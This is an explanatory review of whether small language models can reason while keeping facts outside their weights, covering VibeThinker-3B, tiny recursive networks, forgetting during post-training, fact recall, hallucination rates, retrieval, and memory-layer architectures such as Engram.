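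Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that reasoning about checkable problems repeats the same few operations: searching, checking constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. A compact set of parameters can hold and reuse these operations. Knowledge of the world takes more parameters because each fact or unusual situation needs its own space, so a model has to be large to cover many of them. They present their model as evidence that small models can reason deeply while large ones provide breadth, but they do not claim that it matches large models in general.

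### Do the scores show that reasoning compresses?

The results show that a great deal of contest mathematics fits into 3 billion parameters, which is surprising and important. The broader hypothesis depends on GPQA-Diamond testing knowledge and the other benchmarks testing reasoning, but the scores don't separate the two that clearly.

Qwen3.5-4B is only a third larger than VibeThinker-3B, yet it scores six points higher on GPQA-Diamond. Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, with 14 billion parameters, scores 81.9%, almost the same as DeepSeek V3.2 with 671 billion. That would be very odd if the test mainly measured how many facts a model can hold, since Li's survey of 93 models found that recall of obscure facts rises steadily with size. Training choices clearly matter too. Weibo started VibeThinker-3B from a model built for programming and trained it mostly on contest problems, which may partly explain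 its weaker science results.

VibeThinker-3B is also far from ignorant. It scores 70.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing gets 25% and SmolLM3, another model with 3 billion parameters, gets 41.7%. By Allen-Zhu and Li's measure, VibeThinker-3B can store up to 0.75 gigabytes of facts. It surely knows less than a trillion-parameter model, but nobody has published a measurement of how much it knows, so we can't say whether it knows as little as Karpathy's core, which was supposed to have almost no obscure knowledge.

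OJBench poses a different problem for the hypothesis. Competitive programming has precise rules and automatic checks, so the skill should compress well into a small model, but VibeThinker-3B scores 20 points below Gemini 3 Pro and 10 below DeepSeek V3.2. There may be a similar gap in mathematics that the easier tests don't show. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the difference between VibeThinker-3B's 94.3% and Gemini 3 Pro's 91.7% is less than one problem, and the strongest models have little room to score higher. LeetCode has the same weakness, since the top model passed every attempt. On IMO-AnswerBench, where there is more room, all three larger models in the table score higher than VibeThinker-3B.

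One explanation is that hard programming problems need unusual algorithms, which are methods rather than facts but still take up room in a model. This would fit the finding by Huang and colleagues that small models tend to miss rare skills. Reasoning would then have a compact core of common methods and a long tail of uncommon ones, which a model would need to cover much as it does facts.

VibeThinker-3B also provides little evidence about whether a small model could have learned to reason from scratch, or whether a developer could have left the facts out of the base model's training text. The base model had already learned from a very large body of text, and stronger models wrote the solutions that VibeThinker-3B imitated. This doesn't count against Karpathy's view, because he expected the core to come from a larger model.

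Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* raises two further problems with the comparison. The other models' scores come from published reports and leaderboards, not from one shared test, so differences of a point or two mean little. And Weibo did not train versions with each stage left out, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's performance came from the teachers' solutions and how much from reinforcement learning. If most of it came from the teachers, the result would mainly show how well a small model can copy.

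Finally, the comparison models in the table were no longer the best by the end of 2026. By then, the strongest models had proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. No one has reported a comparable result from a model with 3 billion parameters, and contest scores can't be used to estimate how far such a model is from achieving one.

### Outside tests

There are few independent evaluations of VibeThinker-3B, and the most informative one is small. A user reported trying the model on 80 ZebraLogic puzzles, in a discussion on WeiboAI's page for it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. These puzzles give clues such as "the doctor lives next to the person with the cat", and the solver has to work out who lives where and what belongs to whom. The user chose the smaller sizes. A grid with three houses and three features has 216 possible arrangements, and one with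 four of each has about 332,000.

The model got 54 of the 80 puzzles right at the first attempt. Some of its failures were only in how it formatted the answer, so the user let it try again up to five times. Even with credit for the three puzzles whose answers it never formatted correctly, it reached 85%, about the same as a compressed copy of Qwen3.5-4B. The user concluded that it was nowhere near the frontier in logical reasoning.

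With 80 puzzles, the true figure could easily be eight points higher or lower, and one user's set-up may have faults. Still, these puzzles need almost no factual knowledge and have answers that a computer can check, so a compact, general reasoning core should handle them easily. VibeThinker-3B beats Qwen3.5-4B by 28 points on olympiad mathematics but apparently doesn't beat it on these puzzles. Its mathematics score therefore looks more like the result of excellent training in mathematics and programming than of a general reasoning core.

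The model also lacks the ability to look things up, the other half of Karpathy's and Altman's design. TerraBytes' *VibeThinker 3B*, a copy of the official description, warns that Weibo did not train the model to call tools or work as an agent, and recommends larger models for broad knowledge. In *A masterpiece*, another discussion on Hugging Face, the developers suggest that adding tool use to such a small model should be fairly cheap. A user who tried this found the retrained model prone to overthinking.

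### Tiny networks that know nothing about the world

The question of hidden knowledge does not arise for two much smaller models, because they were not trained on text. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), introduced in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), has 7 million parameters in two layers. At 2 bits per parameter, TRM can store less than 2 megabytes of information.

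Both work on puzzles such as Sudoku, mazes and the coloured grids of the ARC tests, and both run the same small networks over and over. TRM starts with a rough answer *y* to a puzzle *x* and a set of working notes *z*. It updates the notes several times, then uses them to improve the answer:

*z* ← *f*(*z*, *y* + *x*), repeated

*y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*), once

The function *f* is the two-layer network, and it takes *x* and *y* as vectors. TRM, a small looped transformer, runs the whole cycle up to 16 times, so it can correct mistakes in its earlier answers.

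HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, better than DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of the parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the 2025 contest, lists TRM as the first-place paper.

HRM has a brain-inspired design with two networks that run at different speeds, a slow one for high-level work and a fast one for details. In August 2025, ARC Prize published an analysis of what drove its score. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) summarises the later analyses of HRM as suggesting that most of the gain came from repetition and little from the hierarchy. TRM supports this, since it uses one network for both jobs and does better than HRM with about a quarter of the parameters.

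These models are the clearest evidence that some difficult puzzles can be solved without facts about the world. They also suggest that Patel was right to doubt Karpathy's minimum of a billion parameters, at least for a narrow task. But Jolicoeur-Martineau's TRM, like AlphaGo Zero, reasons very well about only one kind of problem. It can't read a question, so someone has to turn each problem into a grid and train the network on that type of puzzle. TRM never has to work out what kind of problem it is facing, which is a large part of human reasoning.

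TRM's lead over large language models was also brief. They went from below its 8% on ARC-AGI-2 to 95.8% in little more than a year. So a model without factual knowledge can beat one with a lot of it, but this doesn't mean that knowledge held the larger model back.

### Do the learned examples carry the reasoning?

Goedecke accepts that small models have become very good. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on the broad exam MMLU, and a Gemma model 58 times smaller scores about 65%. But he doubts that anyone can remove nearly all of a model's general knowledge and keep its reasoning. People learn a technique from concrete examples and can use it more generally only after practising it many times. The examples may be "load-bearing", meaning that a model that lost all knowledge of them would also lose the technique.

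Suppose someone learned proof by contradiction from the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. They might later forget that proof and still be able to use the method. Or they might need to recall the proof and adapt it to each new problem, in which case they would lose the method if they forgot the proof.

The experiments so far favour the first case for simple reasoning. Ruis and colleagues found that a model's arithmetic drew on documents that demonstrated a procedure, regardless of the numbers in them. In the loss-curvature experiment, logic survived edits that removed nearly all recitation, but arithmetic did not. Strong models lost only a few points when Tighidet and colleagues replaced real names and dates with invented ones.

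None of this fully answers Goedecke's argument. A model could lose the exact wording of its examples but keep enough of their structure to reason by analogy, and none of these experiments removed general knowledge. VibeThinker-3B doesn't settle the question either, because nobody knows how much of its teachers' solutions it retains in some form. Karpathy would keep a basic curriculum of knowledge, so he and Goedecke disagree less than they seem to. Their dispute is over how much counts as basic, and an expert in medicine or law would need a much longer curriculum than someone solving contest problems.

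Goedecke also objects that good reasoning may need broad concepts, which small models may have no room for. He cites research by Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a larger one also had recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet". Someone with the concept of a pet can apply a lesson about dogs to cats. A lack of broad concepts would explain why a small model can be excellent on the kinds of problem it has practised and ordinary elsewhere, which is how VibeThinker-3B looks on limited evidence. But a poor match between logic puzzles and its training would explain that just as well. Testing which explanation is right would require giving a small model and a large one the same broad post-training, supplying every fact they needed, and trying both on kinds of problem that neither had practised.

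## Does training a model to reason make it lose facts?

Training a model to reason usually makes it lose only a small share of its facts, and thinking before it answers lets it recall some facts it otherwise couldn't. Narrow training on mathematics or code can make it lose many more. Making up answers is a separate problem, since a model that has lost no facts can still do it when it doesn't know the answer.

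A single wrong answer doesn't show whether a model has lost a fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning switched off, it answered 2019, a year too late. Later training might have erased the right year from the weights. The weights might still have held the year, but the model failed to retrieve it. Or the model might never have learned the year and guessed. The weights probably did hold it, because the same model answered correctly with reasoning switched on.

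### What new training overwrites

A network uses the same weights for many purposes, so training it on something new can destroy what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a transformer with only 2 million parameters, trained first to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them, and add modulo 1,000, in that order. Each new task wiped out the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. Nothing in the training discouraged this, because every example came from the new task.

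Reasoning training comes after pretraining, so it could overwrite facts the model learned during pretraining. The risk may depend on whether a lab uses reinforcement learning or fine-tunes the model on examples.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Both methods used the same prompts, and reinforcement learning rewarded only success. Gentler training causes less forgetting whatever the method, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. For the language model, they measured forgetting on six older benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, programming and similar abilities.

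The model's scores on earlier tasks barely changed when it learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell substantially when it was fine-tuned on examples. The drop was worst when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain from fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on the earlier tasks.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour less. To test it, they used a small image network that had to label handwritten digits, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit. Suppose the network sees a 4 and initially gives "4" a probability of 50%, "3" 40% and "2" 10%. Reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers that the network already gives, so it tends towards 83% for "4" and 17% for "2". A set of examples might instead label every even digit "2", which pushes that answer to 100%. Both results are perfect on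 the new task, but the second is much further from where the network started. One way to measure the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

distance = the sum over all answers of *p*(new) × ln(*p*(new) ÷ *p*(old))

This gives 0.51 for the first change and 2.30 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a version of this measure weighted by the old probabilities predicted forgetting best. In the image network, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. The distance the network's weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

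Fine-tuning on correct labels calculated to change the network's behaviour least caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original behaviour, which other methods can also be designed to do.

In language models, the same measure explained 71% of the variation, a weaker but still substantial fit. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds in frontier models. It is also unclear why a large change on the new task would damage unrelated knowledge.

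### Losses counted question by question

Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another keeps the same score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers to individual questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks before and after training, for almost 30 combinations of model and training. It counts the answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, then subtracts the changes expected from guessing.

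Two descendants of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model make a good comparison. One went through ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The other, QwQ-32B, learned to reason at length. These are the shares of all questions that each model lost and gained, in per cent:

| Questions | Instruction tuning: lost | Instruction tuning: gained | Reasoning training: lost | Reasoning training: gained |
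|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.7 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Liberal arts | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Science and technology | 4.4 | 9.5 | 2.2 | 13.8 |
| Mathematics | 4.5 | 15.9 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| "Knowledge" | 15.3 | 7.7 | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| "Culture" | 15.2 | 3.0 | 15.7 | 2.9 |

This model lost slightly less when it learned to reason than when it learned to follow instructions. The last two rows are weak evidence that factual knowledge declines most, because their names are misleading. "Culture" consists of questions about sport and film recommendations, and "knowledge" includes counting objects and understanding short stories. History, geography, law and medicine are in the liberal arts and science rows, where QwQ-32B gained more than it lost. Reasoning training probably didn't teach it much history, so the gains there more likely come from better use of what it had already learned.

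Narrow training did far more damage. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained heavily on mathematics, lost the correct answers to 28.8% of all questions, more than half of those its predecessor could answer without guessing. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason about code lost 17.7%. Some of that second loss may not be forgetting, because code models sometimes put the answer inside a Python program or gave a number where the test required a letter. VibeThinker-3B, whose training was similarly narrow, may have lost some knowledge too.

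Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting whether models learned to reason from examples or by reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict *RL's Razor*. But they compared finished models that differed in data as well as method, so they couldn't isolate the method's effect. The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because several of the example-trained models they tested learned from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor*, fine-tuning on examples written by such a model caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself.

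### Adding facts without losing the old ones

Critics want models that keep learning after release, which would require a lasting solution to forgetting. One approach is to change as few weights as possible. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues replaced the feed-forward part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots. The model reads only a few slots for each token, so most of the memory is unused in any given prediction.

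Updating every slot that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, since some of those slots also help with grammar or common topics. The researchers therefore scored each slot:

score = share of this batch's reads × ln((*B* + 1) ÷ (*b* + 1))

*B* is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and *b* is the number of those batches that used the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that all 1,000 used scores zero, since ln(1) is zero. For a slot that nine used, the logarithm is 4.6. Training then changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots in each batch.

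The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and then tested it on other general-knowledge questions. Ordinary fine-tuning cut its score on those questions by 89%. LoRA, a popular method that trains small additions to the model and leaves the original weights alone, cut it by 71%. Sparse memory fine-tuning cut it by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. A later attempt to reproduce the method had less favourable results. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added a sparse memory to a half-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it on medical exam questions. Forgetting stayed within about a point, but the exam score rose by only 2.5 points, less than with LoRA or ordinary fine-tuning.

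Another approach is to let the model teach itself. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a model, only one of which sees an expert's answer. The other copy tries the question, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the first. Because the model learns from text in its own style, its behaviour changes less than if it had copied the expert directly. A 7-billion-parameter model learned three skills in sequence this way and kept each one as it learned the next.

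Self-distillation also worked for teaching the model new facts. The researchers trained it on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which it had never seen. It answered 80% of questions about them completely correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 89% after self-distillation. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 80% and 98%. But self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and it doesn't eliminate forgetting.

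One of their tests shows that teaching a model new knowledge can also damage its reasoning. They fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical answers without reasoning steps. Its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its responses became about 30% shorter, apparently because it had learned from the terse answers to reason less. Self-distillation on the same data raised its accuracy to 43.7%.

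Marek and colleagues got the cleanest results with replay, which mixes old material into the new training. Labs rarely release their pretraining data, but a language model can write a substitute. Given nothing except the marker that opens a text, a small Llama model produced the beginnings of medical reports, fairy tales and Python programs. The researchers then taught it Verilog, a language for designing chips, and penalised any change in its predictions on the text it had written:

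total loss = loss on the new material + λ × change in predictions on the old

With a large enough λ, the model learned Verilog and lost almost nothing on three tests of science and general knowledge.

Replay works less well when a model has little spare capacity. A model with 6 million parameters, pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, could improve its Spanish without harming its English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, a model of the same size could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Karpathy's cognitive core could face the same problem, because a small model trained on a great deal of text has little capacity left. It could avoid this if its training text left out most facts from the start.

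These experiments use small models, and none has shown a model learning for years without losing anything. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods and found that reinforcement learning worked best for facts that change over time but was sensitive to errors in the reward.

### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

Much of what looks like missing knowledge is still in the weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the article's text up to where the fact appeared and asking it to continue the text or answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the article, in different wordings and in both directions. For example, a model might know that Oasis played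 their first concert at the Boardwalk club but be unable to name the band that played its first concert there.

The frontier models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the full set without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were failures of recall.

The gap between storing facts and recalling them is clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited articles and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could directly recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Most models also did worse on reversed questions, but not when they were given a list of possible answers, so they could recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

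The definitions somewhat exaggerate the gap between stored and known facts. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two prompts, but as known only if it usually got all four questions right. Wikipedia is also an easy test, since pretraining probably covers it well. Li's survey found that recall of very obscure facts still depends heavily on model size. Even so, a wrong answer to an ordinary factual question is poor evidence that training erased the fact.

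### Why thinking helps with simple facts

In the strongest models in that study, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. So thinking mostly helps models recall facts they have already stored. This is surprising because a question about a single date or name doesn't seem to require reasoning.

Gekhman and colleagues studied why it helps, using models that can run with reasoning on or off. Questions labelled as needing several steps benefited no more than simple ones, so the gain wasn't mainly from breaking a question into parts. They then replaced the model's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length, and had it answer again. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with one attempt per question:

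| Before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler text | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Filler has no useful content, so the improvement must come from something else. With reasoning mode on, the model did worse when the filler sentence appeared only once than with the longer filler, so the extra computation itself helps, and reasoning mode alone doesn't explain the improvement. More filler helped only up to a point, and on SimpleQA-Verified the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens.

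On a single attempt, filler provided most of the gain. But when the researchers gave the model up to 100 attempts and checked whether any was right, no amount of filler matched real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must matter too.

The second mechanism is priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong person when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. The researchers collected the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the model with reasoning off. It again named Birendra. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, lists of related facts beat filler of similar length and recovered most of the benefit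 of reasoning.

Priming complicates the plan to remove facts from a model. If a model recalls one fact through related ones, deleting obscure facts could make some of the remaining ones harder to recall, though nobody has tested this directly.

Developers can also train a model to recall facts better. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used reinforcement learning on trivia questions, rewarding correct answers given without access to documents. GPT-OSS-20B improved from 60.1% to 70.0% on new questions from the same collection, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on questions people had typed into Google. On SimpleQA, which asks about harder facts, its score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be chance. Better recall can't supply facts that a 20-billion-parameter model never stored. The training also didn't produce visibly better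 reasoning, and sometimes the model only stated the right answer sooner.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

Ma and Hewitt's reward gave the model nothing for a wrong answer or for saying that it didn't know, so guessing could only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models have the same flaw. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns zero. Labs that train and select models for high scores on these tests will end up with models that guess.

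One proposal is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question, give one point for a correct answer, and deduct *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. With a threshold of 75%, the deduction is three points. A model that is 60% sure then loses 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 90% sure gains 0.6.

Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of the false answers to pretraining, not scoring. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has little basis for answering correctly about one it has seen only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to give false answers for at least about a fifth of birthdays.

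Independent tests in late 2026 found enormous differences in how often leading models guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra's results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, covers the other three models here:

| Model | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
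| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, with abstentions making up the rest, so Astra's 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are false. A model that abstained on every question would have a perfect rate of zero but be useless. A model that gets 70 out of 100 questions right and has a rate of 59% gives about 18 false answers and abstains on 12. A model that gets only 30 right, with a rate of 25%, also gives about 18 false answers.

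Astra answered more of the test's questions correctly than every other model except Claude Fable 5.2, so its high rate is not a sign that it lost facts. It often guesses when it lacks the answer.

Reasoning could plausibly cause more factual errors, because a model that thinks at length may recall something false and build on it. When Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the reasoning chains with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Part of that gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when they compared attempts at the same question. Calderon and colleagues note that earlier studies conflict on whether reasoning raises or lowers hallucination overall.

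Reasoning ability, however, doesn't easily explain why guessing rates differ so much between labs. On the Artificial Analysis index of general capability, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 at their top settings, yet one guessed on 11% of the questions it couldn't answer and the other on 50%. A strong reasoner evidently doesn't have to guess as often as the second. A lab can also reduce hallucinations from one model to the next. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a French news report, says that model hallucinates significantly less and performs well in programming.

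The spread most likely comes from what the labs reward in post-training, but they haven't published enough to confirm this. Four models from three companies are also too few to establish a general relationship. A better test would train two copies of one base model to reason, penalising false answers in only one of them, and compare how often each abstains. The result would matter a great deal for a small model that looks up most of its facts, because it has to detect that it lacks a fact before it will search.

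## Can facts be kept outside the model without weakening its reasoning?

Fairly small experiments suggest that the answer is mostly yes. Developers can move many facts into documents, a database or a lookup table, and the model still handles language about as well as before. In one design, reasoning scores rose, although a second lab didn't see that gain when it kept the model's total size the same. The models that store the fewest facts in their own weights have under 400 million parameters, too few to test hard reasoning.

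### Searching at the time of use

The simplest design is retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a collection for documents related to the question and puts them in the context window, where the model reads them before answering. The model doesn't change, so this adds an outside source of facts without removing any from the weights.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried this with GPT-2, using the version with 355 million parameters and supplying the four most relevant Wikipedia articles. They compared it with a model of the same size that they had trained to use a database:

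| Model | Facts correct in written biographies | Statements completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 15.2% | 28.4% |
| GPT-2 with four articles | 20.1% | 75.8% |
| Model trained to use a database | 23.9% | 58.7% |

In the second test, the model had to supply one missing fact, such as a person's profession. The articles helped a great deal with this, but much less with biographies. Zhao and colleagues noticed that small models often use retrieved text poorly and get distracted by irrelevant parts of it. Strong models have less trouble. They correctly answered more than nine in ten questions about articles full of invented facts.

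The last two rows aren't directly comparable because the GPT-2 scores match those of OpenAI's original model, which was trained on different text than the database model was.

### Models that learn to ask a database

The database model learned during pretraining to leave certain facts out of its weights. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model trained on those examples then did the same for about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For example, in a sentence about Napoleon's birth, the markup inserts a lookup just before the date, with an entity (Napoleon), a relation (birth date) and the value to return.

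Training then skips the returned values:

loss = the sum of −log *p*(token) over all tokens except the returned values

The model therefore learns to write the lookup and to continue the sentence afterwards, but it gains nothing by memorising the date. When the model runs, software compares each lookup with 54.6 million stored facts and inserts the closest match. General knowledge, such as that Napoleon had a mother and was born somewhere, stays in the model's weights.

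Such a model with 382 million parameters got 31.9% of the facts in its biographies right. An ordinary model trained on the same text got 14.0%, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters got 34.0%. On five tests of language understanding, the model did about as well as the ordinary one. Switching off the database cut its biography score to 12.8%, so most of its advantage came from the database. The weights still held some facts, since the model could complete 38.5% of statements without the database.

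Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, removed the need to write a query in words. When their model produces a special marker, the software takes the model's internal vector at that point and finds the stored entry with the most similar vector. For training, they paired each fact with a written question that it answers. Training pulls the vector for the fact's position toward the vector for its question and away from the vectors for other questions.

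These are the scores, in per cent, for models with 360 million parameters trained on 90 billion tokens of educational web text:

| Test | Ordinary model | With database | Same model, database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |

This tiny model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5's public leaderboard score on SimpleQA. Its language understanding remained similar to the ordinary model's.

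This experiment comes fairly close to testing whether a model must memorise facts to learn to reason. Both models read real facts during training, but training rewarded only one for storing them. The other stored far fewer, with no visible harm to its general language skills. But understanding a paragraph is much easier than proving a theorem. Zhao and colleagues list complex reasoning as an open challenge for these models, and an ordinary model of this size would also be bad at it.

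### Lookup tables inside the network

A memory layer keeps the facts within the model but uses only a tiny part of the store for each token. It works like attention, except that the keys and values are weights learned in training and don't come from the text. The layer compares a query *q* with all the keys, selects the few that match best, and averages their values:

output = the sum of *s*ᵢ*v*ᵢ over the selected slots

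Here *v*ᵢ is the value in slot *i*, and the weights *s*ᵢ, which add up to one, are larger for closer matches.

With millions of slots, comparing the query with every key would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) avoided this by making each key from two halves. Pairing 4,096 first halves with 4,096 second halves gives 16.8 million keys, but the layer scores only the 8,192 halves and then combines the best ones. The search is still exact because a key's score is the sum of its halves' scores. A 12-layer transformer with one such memory did better than a 24-layer transformer without one, and ran twice as fast.

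In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta enlarged these memories to 128 billion parameters. Their model with 1.3 billion ordinary parameters scored 32.6 on TriviaQA without a memory and 62.1 with the largest one. Llama 2 7B, trained with about ten times as much computation, scored 64.0. A memory was also clearly better than extra experts for storing facts. A mixture of experts scored only 31.5, while a model with a smaller memory and about the same total number of parameters as the mixture scored 42.9.

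After a trillion tokens of training, adding a memory to a model with 8 billion parameters raised its TriviaQA score from 63.6 to 68.2 and its MMLU score from 59.7 to 63.0. The effect on coding was less clear. One coding score rose from 29.9 to 31.7, a difference of three problems out of 164, and another fell from 44.2 to 42.2. In smaller models, replacing more than about three feed-forward layers with memory layers made results worse, so memory lookup could not replace all of the network's computation.

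### Engram and the unexpected gain in reasoning

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's Engram, which looks up short phrases instead of searching by meaning. At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring details such as capital letters. A fixed formula turns each phrase into several addresses in a large table, and Engram retrieves the vectors stored there. Different phrases can share an address, but they are unlikely to share all their addresses.

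A phrase always gets the same vectors, whatever the passage is about. The model therefore uses a gate to decide how much of the result to use:

gate = σ(*h* · *k* / √*d*)

Here *h* is the model's current vector, which reflects the earlier text, *k* is a vector calculated from the table's output, and *d* is the number of entries in each. The model rescales both vectors first. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so output that doesn't suit the context has almost no effect.

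Cheng and colleagues tested different ways to divide a model's inactive parameters (those not used for a given token) between experts and the table, keeping total size and computation per token constant. Loss was lowest when the table got 20% to 25% of these parameters. At about 60%, the model did roughly as well as with no table, and beyond that it did worse.

They then trained two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens. The second had 55 routed experts per layer instead of 72, which freed 5.7 billion parameters for a table.

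| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Reasoning improved at least as much as recall did, which suggests the table does more than store facts. Cheng and colleagues think it saves the model layers of processing. They cite earlier work that traced how a model processes the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". After two layers, the model's state at the last word represented Wales the country. By the fourth layer it represented a royal title, and by the sixth it represented Diana herself. A table can supply much of this at once, which leaves more layers for the rest of the problem. Consistent with this, the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled roughly the twelfth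 layer of the model without it. *Lngram* (2026), which looks up patterns in the model's internal states instead of its tokens, also reports greater effective depth and better reasoning.

The table also holds facts. When Cheng and colleagues switched it off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They gave less weight to the results on other tasks because removing a part the model had trained with could disrupt its performance in unpredictable ways. The test therefore doesn't show how well the rest of the network reasons on its own.

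Alibaba's Qwen team tested a similar table, with weaker results. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that, at a fixed total size, the loss was also lowest with about a quarter of the budget in the table, but benchmark scores did not clearly improve. BIG-Bench Hard went from 65.7 to 65.5 and MATH from 46.0 to 46.6. Adding a table on top of the existing experts raised BIG-Bench Hard from 53.4 to 57.6 and MATH from 32.5 to 37.3. When the team made that table four times larger, the loss kept falling but MATH fell to 35.3.

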